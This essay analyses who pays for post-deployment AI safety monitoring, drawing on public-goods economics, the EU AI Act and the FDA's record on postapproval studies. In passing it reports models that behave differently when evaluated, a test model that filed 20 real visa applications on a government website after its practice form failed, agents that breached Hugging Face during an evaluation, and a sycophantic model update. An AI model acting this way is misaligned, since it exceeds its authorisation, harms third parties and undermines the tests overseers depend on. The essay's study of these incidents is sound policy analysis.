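# Who Pays for Safety Monitoring of AI Systems After Deployment

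## What has to be watched after release, and who pays for it now

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing information about how an AI system behaves, how people use it and what harm it causes after its release. Two kinds of organisation carry most of the responsibility. The developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model. The deployer uses it, for example a hospital that drafts prescriptions with it or a bank that screens loan applications. Often a software company builds a product on the developer's model and sells it to the deployer. Regulators, academics and volunteers also keep track of what goes wrong. Monitoring costs money, and it tends to be underfunded because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it.

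Rao, Keller and colleagues surveyed the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They held three workshops with federal staff, companies and academics, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted their findings into gaps, barriers and open questions. The report describes difficulties more than it explains how to monitor systems. Many of its quotations come from the workshop hosts' notes of what anonymous attendees said, so a complaint in it is evidence that someone in the field has met a problem, but not of how common the problem is.

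### Why tests before release cannot settle safety

Developers now commonly test a model before they release it, but this is not enough, partly because tests can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in every 100,000 conversations. A developer testing it on 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. To be 95% sure that the true rate is below one in 100,000, the developer would need roughly 300,000 test conversations without a single failure. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about a hundred of these mistakes daily. One good answer also proves little, because the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, as Rao and colleagues point out.

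Even 300,000 clean tests would be useful only if they resembled real use, which is hard to foresee. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, observe that a system's performance may change in a new context or once somebody connects it to another tool, such as a web browser. They add that nobody can anticipate everything that happens when two AI systems interact. That worry has grown with the spread of agents, AI systems that act on their own to carry out tasks. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were built for unconstrained environments, and most of those could, for example, browse the web or control a computer.

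The system changes too. Attendees at the NIST workshops said it was hard to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases, and a hospital that validated a tool in March may be running a different version by June. Even when the model stays the same, its accuracy can shift as patients, drugs and record-keeping habits change, an effect engineers call drift.

Some models can detect that someone is evaluating them, so they may act differently in tests than in service. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, write for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended. They see monitoring as an increasingly critical part of the answer. But they also report that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected, so monitoring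 is not a dependable safeguard either.

None of this makes testing beforehand pointless. Without a baseline from before release, nobody can tell that performance has slipped afterwards.

### What there is to watch

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended;
- operations: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure;
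- human factors: how people and the system affect each other;
- security: where the system is open to attack and misuse;
- compliance: whether it keeps to laws, standards and internal rules;
- large-scale impacts: the wide downstream effects on people.

Some categories find a payer more easily than others. An outage costs the affected company money, so it generally needs little persuasion to pay for operational monitoring. Monitoring of large-scale impacts has no obvious customer. The harm may be spread so thinly over thousands of people that no individual case reveals it, and the field has not yet settled on ways to measure it. Practitioners in the workshops gave more attention to human factors than the papers did, which, according to the survey, suggests that research has neglected them.

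Other gaps apply to all six. There are no trusted common standards for methods and tools. Organisations share little about what they find, partly because logs contain personal data and partly because disclosure can expose them to legal risk. Attendees also said that nobody has a reason to pay for monitoring as an extra feature unless customers want it. The survey also leaves unanswered one attendee's basic question, "Who should do monitoring?"

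### Four layers of work

Several parties already do some of this monitoring. The work falls into four layers by who does it: developers' checks on their own services, deployers' checks in their own settings, shared collection of incidents, and independent analysis or investigation across companies.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated checks developers run on their own services. Filters and classifiers screen the model's inputs and outputs in real time. Slower, more demanding classifiers re-examine whatever the quick ones flag, and other monitors periodically review the accumulated logs. People sort the resulting alerts. Taylor and colleagues note that one language model now commonly monitors another, reading an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) says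 effective monitoring can catch mistakes and unauthorised actions or strategies.

The developer pays for this monitoring out of revenue or investors' money, and recovers what it can through its prices. Designing the classifiers and logging is largely a fixed cost. The cost of running them and paying people to review alerts rises with every conversation, and agents' long tasks are especially expensive to monitor. No large developer's spending on monitoring is public. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned "significant costs", but Rao and colleagues give no figure.

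The developer also sees the results first, and to a large extent chooses who sees them next. As of 30 November 2026, companies still decided how, when and what to report after an AI system broke out of its limits, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one such case. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them. Officials heard about the applications from Anthropic itself, and the public heard in October. Although this happened in testing, a developer has much the same control over who sees its records of customer use. The White House has since put an official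 in charge of designing a process for developers to flag such incidents.

Automated checks also miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The figure covers service incidents of all kinds, not just those that hurt someone, and harm that appears only outside the service should be even harder to detect automatically.

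Deployers have to monitor some effects in their own setting, because a developer cannot tell from its logs whether a loan applicant was creditworthy or whether a doctor who relies on an AI tool is getting worse at working without it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, describes a Polish doctor whose skills eroded in this way. To find out whether the same is happening to its own staff, a hospital has to compare their work with and without the tool, on its own patients.

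The deployer pays for this monitoring out of its operating budget, mostly in staff time. Setting up logs, training staff and assembling a set of cases with known right answers are fixed costs, but every deployer bears them separately, so a hundred hospitals may each pay for much the same preparation. The cost of reviewing outputs grows with use. Correct answers to compare against are often late, costly or unavailable, and attendees at the NIST workshops found qualified people hard to hire. There is no public total for this spending. Much of it is probably invisible even to the deployer, since it consists of the minutes nurses or clerks spend rereading AI output. Chakravorti similarly notes that companies can oversell AI's productivity benefits if they leave out the cost of checking the work.

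Monitoring results usually stay with the deployer's managers, and a developer may learn how customers use its model only if a deployer monitors that use and passes the information on. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains, however, that the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them and keep logs, and that suppliers use the deployers' data in their own monitoring.

**Shared collection of incidents.** An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database takes reports from anyone and keeps a leaderboard of contributors to encourage more reports. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches reputable news media for reports of harm. Chakravorti keeps a register of AI risks, assembled in a research collaboration with Oxfam. It records who bore the costs and had 103 entries in October 2026.

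Universities, charities, volunteers and, in the OECD's case, member governments support these databases, and the results are public. Building a database and agreeing on its categories is a fixed cost. The labour of reading reports, checking them and removing duplicates grows with the number of reports, which depends on how widely people use AI and how willing they are to report. Discussions of the databases rarely cover money. Sidhu and colleagues, for example, compare the databases' definitions, categories and sources at length but don't discuss what they cost to run. Practitioners complain that the databases depend on news coverage. They miss failures that no journalist hears about and no victim recognises as caused by an AI system.

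**Independent analysis and investigation.** Someone outside the companies has to compare them and be able to investigate serious incidents. AISI, a taxpayer-funded directorate of a British government department, is one such body. It compared the hacking abilities of models from several companies and found that two recent open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This kind of comparison requires access to every company's models, but it doesn't show whether the models have harmed anyone.

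There is less investigation of actual incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Matias and Zhang report that other developers then looked for similar incidents and quickly found some that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says the investigations that followed some of these incidents were voluntary and limited, and that they produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Academics fill some of this gap using public records. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), for example, uses incidents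 to test whether the duties in existing regulation work when a deployed system causes harm.

A standing team of investigators is a fixed cost. Other spending rises with the number of companies, models and serious incidents, but hardly at all with the number of conversations. The amount participants spent on the voluntary investigations of 2026 is not public. The public also won't see everything an official investigator sees, because companies may share sensitive findings only with a regulator.

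### A dosing error in twelve hospitals

A hypothetical case shows how well the layers work together. Twelve hospitals use a prescribing assistant built on the same developer's model. After an update, the assistant occasionally reads a child's weight in pounds as kilograms. A child who weighs 20 kilograms (44 pounds) then gets a dose meant for someone who weighs 44 kilograms, about 2.2 times the correct dose. The error happens about once a month in each hospital.

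Nothing looks wrong in the developer's logs, which show a weight, a drug and a dose that fits the weight. The exchange contains no sign of misuse that would lead a classifier to block it. The developer has no way to know what the child really weighs, and its privacy commitments to the hospitals may even prevent it from reading the exchange.

Each hospital does know the child's weight, so its pharmacist notices the odd dose, corrects it and assumes it was a slip. If the hospital catches 20 prescribing errors in an ordinary month, it now catches 21, and the extra one doesn't stand out because the count varies by four or five by chance. The check the hospital paid for has kept its patient safe. Writing up the case for eleven other hospitals would take more staff time and bring the hospital no benefit.

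So the problem may reach the incident databases only when a pharmacist misses an error and a local newspaper reports an injured child, and then only as a single entry. The near misses stay out because AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them, and the databases differ on whether to count them. Pooling the hospitals' totals would not help much either, since 252 errors where 240 were expected is well within chance. Twelve reports, in a common format, of a dose 2.2 times too high would reveal the fault. *The Law of Stop* explains that an EU hospital that had a serious incident would have to tell the supplier before the authorities. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm to have happened, so a prescription corrected before it harmed anyone would not qualify.

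An outside investigator could settle the matter in a few days by comparing doses before and after the update across all twelve hospitals, but would need the hospitals' records, the developer's version history and a reason to look. The developer, the hospitals, the database's donors and the taxpayer have each paid for some of the information, but none of them has paid for the comparison that would reveal the fault.

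### Five ways of paying

Governments and companies have five main ways to pay for monitoring AI systems after release. A legal duty requires each developer to monitor its own systems at its own expense. A levy is a compulsory charge on developers, with the proceeds reserved for a stated purpose such as a public monitor. A customer charge collects money from the organisations and people who deploy or use AI. A shared registry records flaws, incidents or systems in a common format, so that many organisations can split the cost of one record instead of each keeping its own. Tax funding is an appropriation, which a legislature grants to a public body from general taxation, usually for one year at a time.

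## Why shared monitoring gets too little money

Comparing doses across the twelve hospitals would protect every child they treat. The hospitals and the developer would all benefit, but each would benefit just as much if someone else paid for it. Economists call this a public goods problem. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, drew on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to ask whether the idea helps with advanced AI. The idea fits some kinds of monitoring work much better than others.

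### Public, club and private goods

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sorts goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if people can be kept from using it. A private good, such as a loaf of bread, is both rivalrous and excludable, while a public good, such as national defence, is neither. A club good, such as a film in a cinema, is excludable but not rivalrous, because another viewer takes nothing away from the rest while there are empty seats.

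A reviewer's time is a private good, since someone reading one company's alerts can't read another's at the same moment. But the reviewer's findings are non-rivalrous. All twelve hospitals could act on the same warning about pounds and kilograms, and a thirteenth could use it without making it less useful to the others.

Of the four layers of monitoring, developers' checks on their own services come closest to a private good. A filter that blocks fraud protects the developer's customers and reputation, and the company can keep what it learns to itself. Some of the benefit goes to outsiders, such as the pensioner the fraudster would have called. Economists call such an effect an externality. Deployers' checks are similar. The pharmacist protects the hospital's own patient, but the other eleven hospitals could also use what the pharmacist noticed.

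Shared collection of incidents is a public good if anyone can read the records, as with the AI Incident Database, and a club good if only paying members can. Independent analysis is a public good when the investigators publish it. Even if they show it only to a regulator, any safer products that result will also protect people who paid nothing.

The type of good is therefore partly a choice. Charging for access gives a database an income, but it also leaves some hospitals to repeat a mistake that members already know about, even though telling those hospitals would cost almost nothing.

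### How much a public monitor should get

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson set out how much a society should spend on a public good. Buyers of a private good keep buying until one more unit is worth only its price to them. Everyone uses the same unit of a public good, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each person. Spending should rise until the total value of one more unit to everyone equals its cost. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, notes that Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen had understood this condition before Samuelson.

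An invented example shows how far voluntary payment can fall short. Ten AI developers could pay for a public monitor that investigates failures across the industry. If the monitor spends g million dollars a year, each developer gets a benefit worth 2√g million dollars, because there are fewer accidents to damage trust in its products. The public gets a benefit worth 20√g million dollars. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since the monitor finds common faults with the first million dollars and rarer ones with later millions.

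Each extra dollar spent on monitoring benefits one developer by 1/√g, the derivative of 2√g, and the public by 10/√g, the derivative of 20√g. The marginal cost is one dollar.

- A developer acting alone pays until 1/√g = 1, so g = 1. Once any developer has paid that million, the other nine have no reason to add to it.
- Ten developers acting together count all their benefits and pay until 10/√g = 1, so g = 100.
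- Samuelson's condition adds the public's benefit. Spending should rise until 10/√g + 10/√g = 1, so √g = 20 and g = 400.

| Whose benefits count | Total spending ($m) | Benefit to the ten developers ($m) | Benefit to the public ($m) | Total benefit minus spending ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's | 1 | 20 | 20 | 39 |
| All ten developers' | 100 | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Everyone's | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

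When total spending is $1 million, the next dollar would produce $20 of benefit, but a developer that spent it would get only $1 back. Members of the public have no better reason to pay, because if there are 100 million of them, each would get a hundred-thousandth of a cent of benefit from that dollar.

An industry club solves the problem among the developers, and in this example it raises the net gain from $39 million to $300 million. But the club stops at $100 million of spending. Spending another $300 million would bring the developers only $200 million in extra benefit, leaving them $100 million worse off, so they have no reason to vote for it. The extra spending would still be worthwhile overall, because the public would also gain $200 million.

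Private funders would probably choose different things to monitor, too. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) predicted in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that if governments did not invest in monitoring, the private sector would fund schemes that served narrow commercial interests. Jack Clark worked at Anthropic.

The club also has to keep its members. Each of the ten pays $10 million for a benefit of $20 million. If one leaves, the other nine do best by spending $81 million in total, and the company that left gets a benefit of $18 million without paying. A club that shares its findings only with members can prevent this, because a company that left would be back to spending $1 million on its own for a benefit of $2 million. A monitor that publishes everything can't withhold its findings from companies that don't pay, which is an argument for making them pay through a levy.

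Voluntary payment may produce nothing when monitoring cannot start small. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two people who would each gain 100 from something that costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. But if only one pays, that person loses 50 while the other gains 100. Each therefore prefers not to pay, whatever the other does, and nobody builds it. An incident database with a high setup cost could go unbuilt for the same reason.

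The figures of 1, 100 and 400 depend on the square roots and on an even split of the benefit between the developers and the public. The right amount would be 100 if the public gained nothing, and 900 if it gained twice as much as the developers. The example also assumes that people's willingness to pay for safety does not depend on their wealth, an assumption Bergstrom considers convenient but not very realistic.

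Nobody knows the true demand curve for AI monitoring, and asking the companies would not reveal it. According to Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson recognized from the start that people can hide what a public good is worth to them in the hope that others will pay. A developer that expected to be charged in proportion to its answer would have good reason to give a low figure.

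### Who free rides on whom

In the example, a dollar from one developer does as much good as a dollar from any other, but this isn't true of all monitoring. Varian (2002), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, considers a system whose reliability depends on several people's work. Each person i chooses an effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit, and gets a value vᵢ if the system works. That person's expected payoff is P(F)·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ, where F is the effort that counts and P(F) is the chance that the system works. Varian compares three cases of F to city walls: the sum of everyone's efforts (a wall whose strength depends on all its builders), the smallest effort (a wall that is only as good as its lowest point) and the largest effort (a set of walls of which only the highest matters).

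**Total effort.** Incident collection depends largely on how much everyone contributes in total, since a pattern appears only when enough people report it. In Varian's model, the person with the highest value relative to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. Total effort is always too low, and the wrong person may do the work. For example, a children's hospital might care most about dosing errors, while a large hospital chain could collect the reports more cheaply. Real incident reports are less interchangeable than the model assumes, because one hospital cannot report what happened in another, but hospitals are still tempted to leave the paperwork to others.

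Adding identical participants does not increase total voluntary funding, but it does raise the best amount. If the hypothetical industry had twenty developers instead of ten, they would still fund only $1 million in total when acting alone, while the best amount would be $900 million.

Monitoring for misuse is often a **weakest-link** problem, meaning that protection depends on the developer that does least. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can try AI services until they find the one that watches its users least. Extra monitoring by other developers then prevents little, so they have no reason to do more than the laxest one. In Varian's model, the laxest is the developer that benefits least from monitoring relative to its cost, perhaps a small company with little reputation to lose. Adding developers makes it more likely that one of them will find monitoring very expensive, which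 lowers the standard for all of them.

Identical participants do reach the right level in this case if they settle on the best of several possible outcomes. None of them can free ride, because cutting back would lower everyone's protection. But Varian counts only the benefits to the participants. If the benefits to victims of cybercrime are counted too, even identical developers do too little.

Unlike misuse, accidents at each company add to the total no matter how careless the other companies are. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, with most of the damage falling on its competitors. A careful developer likewise protects rivals that have paid nothing for its precautions.

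Investigating a serious incident is a "best-shot" problem, meaning that the result depends mainly on the best single effort. Once one competent team has worked out why an AI system failed, a second team adds little. Only the party with the most to gain relative to its costs will pay for an investigation, and the rest will wait for the answer. If several companies have about the same amount at stake, each may wait for another to begin.

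Underfunding can get worse when one party can commit first. Varian shows that a total-effort or best-shot system is then no more reliable than when the parties decide at the same time, and sometimes less. Suppose the developer with the most at stake announces that it won't pay for an investigation. A rival with slightly less at stake may then pay for one, but it will choose a cheaper one than the first developer would have.

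### Reasons not to look

Free riding explains why a company would rather have someone else pay for monitoring. A company may also prefer no monitoring at all, even if someone else pays, because it would have to act on the findings.

Suppose a search of a developer's logs has a 10% chance of uncovering a serious flaw. Fixing the flaw would save the company $15 million in later losses, but the law would require the company to report it, and the report would bring $20 million in lawsuits, lost sales and official scrutiny. On average, the search would leave the company $500,000 worse off, even if someone else paid for it. If the flaw would cost the public $100 million, the same search is worth $10 million to the public on average. A grant for monitoring would not persuade this company to search its logs, but a penalty for failing to search might.

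These numbers are invented, but the costs they represent are well known in computer security. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* explains that companies keep quiet about attacks because they fear legal trouble, lower sales or a fall in their share price. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds the danger of leaks. In January 2003 a security company, NGSS, stopped working with CERT, a US centre for reporting security problems, after saying that CERT had passed NGSS's reports of software flaws to third parties, including potential competitors.

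Companies in these cases had already found something and were deciding whether to tell anyone. Showing that a company chose not to look is harder, because a search that never happened leaves no record. The incidents that other developers found only after the Hugging Face breach are a possible sign of this, since the evidence was there to find, but the developers may not have thought to look for it.

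A strict duty to report can discourage companies from looking for problems, since a company generally cannot report what it does not know. Keeping findings confidential makes looking less risky for the company, but other companies and the public then learn less from the findings.

### Reasons not to share

A company whose monitoring finds a problem still has to decide whether to tell its rivals. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. In their model, a firm's risk of a breach falls when it spends more and when the other firm shares what it has learned from its own spending.

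If someone could make the firms share at no cost, both would gain. In one numerical example, two firms that would spend 10 and 8 on their own spend about 7 and 6 when they have to share, and both stay as secure as before. Their total of about 13 is still below the roughly 15 that would be best for the two together, because each ignores how its spending protects the other.

When the firms can choose how much to share, however, they share nothing, even though sharing is free in this model. A firm that receives useful information cuts its own security spending, and so has less knowledge to give in return. Each firm foresees this and keeps its information to itself.

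Gal-Or and Ghose get a more hopeful result by including customers' reactions. In their model, customers trust a firm more when they know it learns from a competitor's experience, so sharing can increase sales for both firms. Sharing also makes the firms compete less fiercely on price. The firms then share some information, and they share more when they are large or when their products are close substitutes. But if sharing puts customers off, they share nothing.

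Even in the hopeful case, firms acting separately share less than an industry body that maximises their joint profits would, and that body would share less than a planner who also counts the benefit to customers. The order is the same as in the example of the ten developers because, in both cases, a firm acting alone ignores its competitors' gains and an industry body ignores the gains of everyone outside it. Gal-Or and Ghose conclude that governments should encourage such bodies but stop their members from using them to fix prices.

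They also found that firms share less when security costs rise with sales and sharing lowers those costs. A rival that learns how to protect each sale more cheaply can lower its prices. This applies to AI developers, whose monitoring costs rise with every conversation. A developer that gave its rivals a cheaper way to screen conversations would help them undercut it.

Both papers are theoretical, and they disagree about whether sharing makes firms spend more or less on security. Little data was available at the time to settle the question. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an industry sharing centre. That survey is old and covers ordinary computer security, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says organisations likewise learn about AI failures and attacks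 in isolation and share the lessons "inconsistently, if at all".

### What companies already pay for

Companies' own interests make this problem less severe than it may sound. AI developers do monitor their services, and banks would check for fraud even if nobody forced them to. A developer whose model helps a customer commit a crime may get bad publicity, and it bears the loss if someone steals its model or breaks into its systems. Monitoring also shows a company where its product fails, which it needs to know to improve the product.

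Self-interest can also lead developers to share. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) argues that developers would benefit from sharing some safety information widely, because the information gives little competitive advantage and an AI accident would hurt them all. It cites Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on aviation safety. A concentrated market also helps fund monitoring. If one company replaced the ten in the example and received all of their benefit, it would spend $100 million on monitoring without a club.

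This objection is right about much of the developers' own monitoring and many of the deployers' checks, at least where deployers can see the harm and would be blamed for it, as a hospital would be for a wrong dose. It is weaker where the harm falls on third parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, much of the harm falls on the victim, who may never have been the developer's customer.

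Self-interest has also not been enough to make developers use the safety methods they already have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It calls for stronger incentives and accountability as well as better methods.

The objection holds only in part for shared collection of incidents. Companies may well pay for a members' exchange that warns them about attacks on their own systems. They have much less reason to pay for a public record of harm to other people, especially one that names the companies responsible. The objection is weakest for independent investigation, since a developer has little to gain from a comparison that might rank it last. Yet reputation depends on this outside work. Customers can leave a careless developer only if they learn about the harm and whose system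 caused it, and the developer may be the least likely to tell them.

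## Making each developer pay for its own monitoring

A legal duty to monitor deals with free riding by removing each developer's option to leave monitoring to others. Drug makers already have such duties, and the EU's AI Act introduces similar ones for AI.

### Why the company should pay

The usual argument is that whoever creates a risk should pay to control it, a rule known in environmental policy as the polluter-pays principle. The argument is partly about fairness and partly about prices. Suppose an AI assistant saves a hospital $3 of staff time per prescription, but costs $2.50 to run and another $1 to monitor properly. Each use then wastes 50 cents. If taxpayers cover the monitoring, the hospital pays only $2.50 and buys the assistant anyway. If the seller has to cover it, the price rises to at least $3.50 and the hospital doesn't buy. The seller can win the hospital back by making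 the assistant cheaper to monitor, for instance by having it record the unit of weight used for every dose, which it would have no reason to do if someone else paid for the monitoring.

Another argument for this approach is that the developer holds the logs and version history, knows what it changed in the last update, and is often the only party that can fix the fault. An outside monitor would have to obtain the data and then persuade the developer to act.

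It is less obvious who "the company" is, because a dosing error could start in the developer's model, in the software built on it, or in the way a hospital enters patients' weights. The AI Act gives one party most of the work and requires the others to help.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act's monitoring duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for certain sensitive decisions, such as hiring or lending. The main duty falls on the "provider", the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If a software company sells the prescribing assistant used by the twelve hospitals, that company is the provider, even though it did not train the underlying model. The Act requires the company to have a written agreement with the model's developer on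 the information, technical access and help the company needs.

The provider must write a monitoring plan, as part of the system's technical documentation, and follow it. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, which carries the amended text, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so it can't just wait for complaints. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements and, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The effort should be proportionate to the risk, and a company that already monitors its product under medical device law can add the AI elements to its existing plan.

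Some of the data comes from deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must monitor the system following the provider's instructions, pass on relevant information, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If a hospital has reason to think the assistant is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the assistant.

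The provider then has to act on what it learns. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider with reason to believe its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the deployers where applicable. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes with any deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities.

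Catching the confusion of pounds and kilograms would depend on what the plan covers. The duty to warn and stop wouldn't apply, because the pharmacists don't suspect the system. But if the plan covers every dose that a pharmacist overrides, hospitals would send the provider about twelve matching reports in the first month. If it covers only injuries, the provider would learn little more than it does today. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide and doesn't list what they must send.

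### When the duties begin

The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed much of the high-risk regime because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending law, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, delays the definition of high-risk systems and the duties in Articles 20 and 26. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

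The EU did not postpone the chapter containing Article 72, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the article as applying to AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026. But in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), the European Commission told national governments that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies, so duties elsewhere in the Act have no practical effect before then. The Commission was discussing the proposal rather than the final law, and its example was a different article, but the same reasoning fits Article 72 and means that the monitoring duty binds nobody until December 2027.

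Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a system is already on the market when its starting date arrives, the Act applies only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Further copies of the same model are also exempt. A company that sells its first prescribing assistant in July 2028 could keep selling it under the old rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. AI products change so often that many will probably lose the exemption, but that depends largely on whether regulators treat a new version of the underlying model as a significant change.

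The EU has also made the plan more flexible. The Commission was originally supposed to set a template and a list of required contents by February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin, to publish guidance with a voluntary template. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* shows both the old and new wording.

### What developers publish now

Large developers publish some of what their monitoring finds, and their accounts of misuse are mostly case reports. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 described a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a new classifier to detect similar behaviour. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. In February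 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. A developer would look for such copying even without a legal duty, because the developer is the victim.

Developers also publish accounts of their own failures. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that its evaluations and small-scale trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes bugs that made Claude's answers worse over several weeks and affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. Users complained, but the company's evaluations did not detect the problems they described,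 and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations. These cases qualify the argument that the company has the data, since it may not be free to read the data or may not know what to look for.

Outsiders can check very little of this monitoring. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI chose the definition, built the detector and holds the conversations, so nobody else can repeat the count. The misuse reports cover only cases that the company caught and decided to publish, and without a random sample of conversations outsiders can't estimate how many it missed. A developer that reports few cases may have few criminals among its users or may be bad at finding them.

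### What happened when the FDA ordered studies

US drug regulation offers a longer record of what companies do when the law makes them pay for their own monitoring. Trials before approval are usually too small and short to reveal every side effect, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order the manufacturer to run further studies once a drug is on sale. Congress extended this power in 2007 and allowed the agency to fine companies that don't comply.

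*The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) examined studies dating from 2009 and 2010, which numbered 614 according to The Rheumatologist. After five to six years, companies had completed 54% of them, 25% were delayed or still running, and 20% had not started. *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* (Mezher, 2017) reports the agency's objections. FDA officials said that the analysis mixed studies the agency had ordered with others that companies had only agreed to run, and that the "not started" group included some that had been terminated or that the FDA had excused. By their count, 88% of required studies were on schedule in 2015.

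The disagreement is partly about what to measure. A study due in 2020 counts as on schedule in 2015 even if it hasn't enrolled any patients, but doctors still don't have its results.

Later audits cover different groups of studies. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) gives the agency's figures for September 2024. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* covers studies meant to confirm that drugs approved early, on limited evidence, work. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* covers required studies in children. *Study* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes Maximilian Siebert and colleagues' analysis of trials attached to drugs approved between 2016 and 2023.

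| Source | Studies covered | Finished | Late | Not started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woloshin and colleagues | 614 from 2009–2010, after 5–6 years | 54% | 9% | 20% (disputed) |
| Eglovitch | 316 ordered in fiscal 2018, after 6–7 years | 35% | 24% | Not given |
| *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points* | 52 for drugs approved early, in January 2024 | 50% | 10% | 13% |
| *Pediatric studies and labeling additions* | Studies in children, drugs approved 2011–2023 | Under 25% by the original due date, under 60% after ten years | Not given | Not given |
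| Al-Faruque | 88 trials, drugs approved 2016–2023 | 86% | Not given | Not given |

The 86% figure is an outlier from a narrow sample of 88 trials for 59 drugs, whereas the FDA has ordered an average of about 300 studies a year since 2018. In the other groups, between a third and 60% of studies were finished when the auditors looked, often many years after approval. Some delays are nobody's fault, since it is hard to recruit enough children for a drug trial. The EU has the same problem. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* found that by December 2018 companies had met all their obligations on time for 5 of 17 cancer approvals in the US, and for only one in the EU.

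Companies' reporting is uneven too. Siebert and colleagues found published results for 94% of the efficacy trials but only 75% of the safety trials. In the paediatric audit, adding an approval for children to a drug's label took six years, and adding a finding that the drug was unsafe or didn't work in children took eight. Companies must also send the FDA a yearly progress report for each drug with open studies. By Eglovitch's figures, the FDA did not receive 101 of the 750 reports due in fiscal 2024 during that year.

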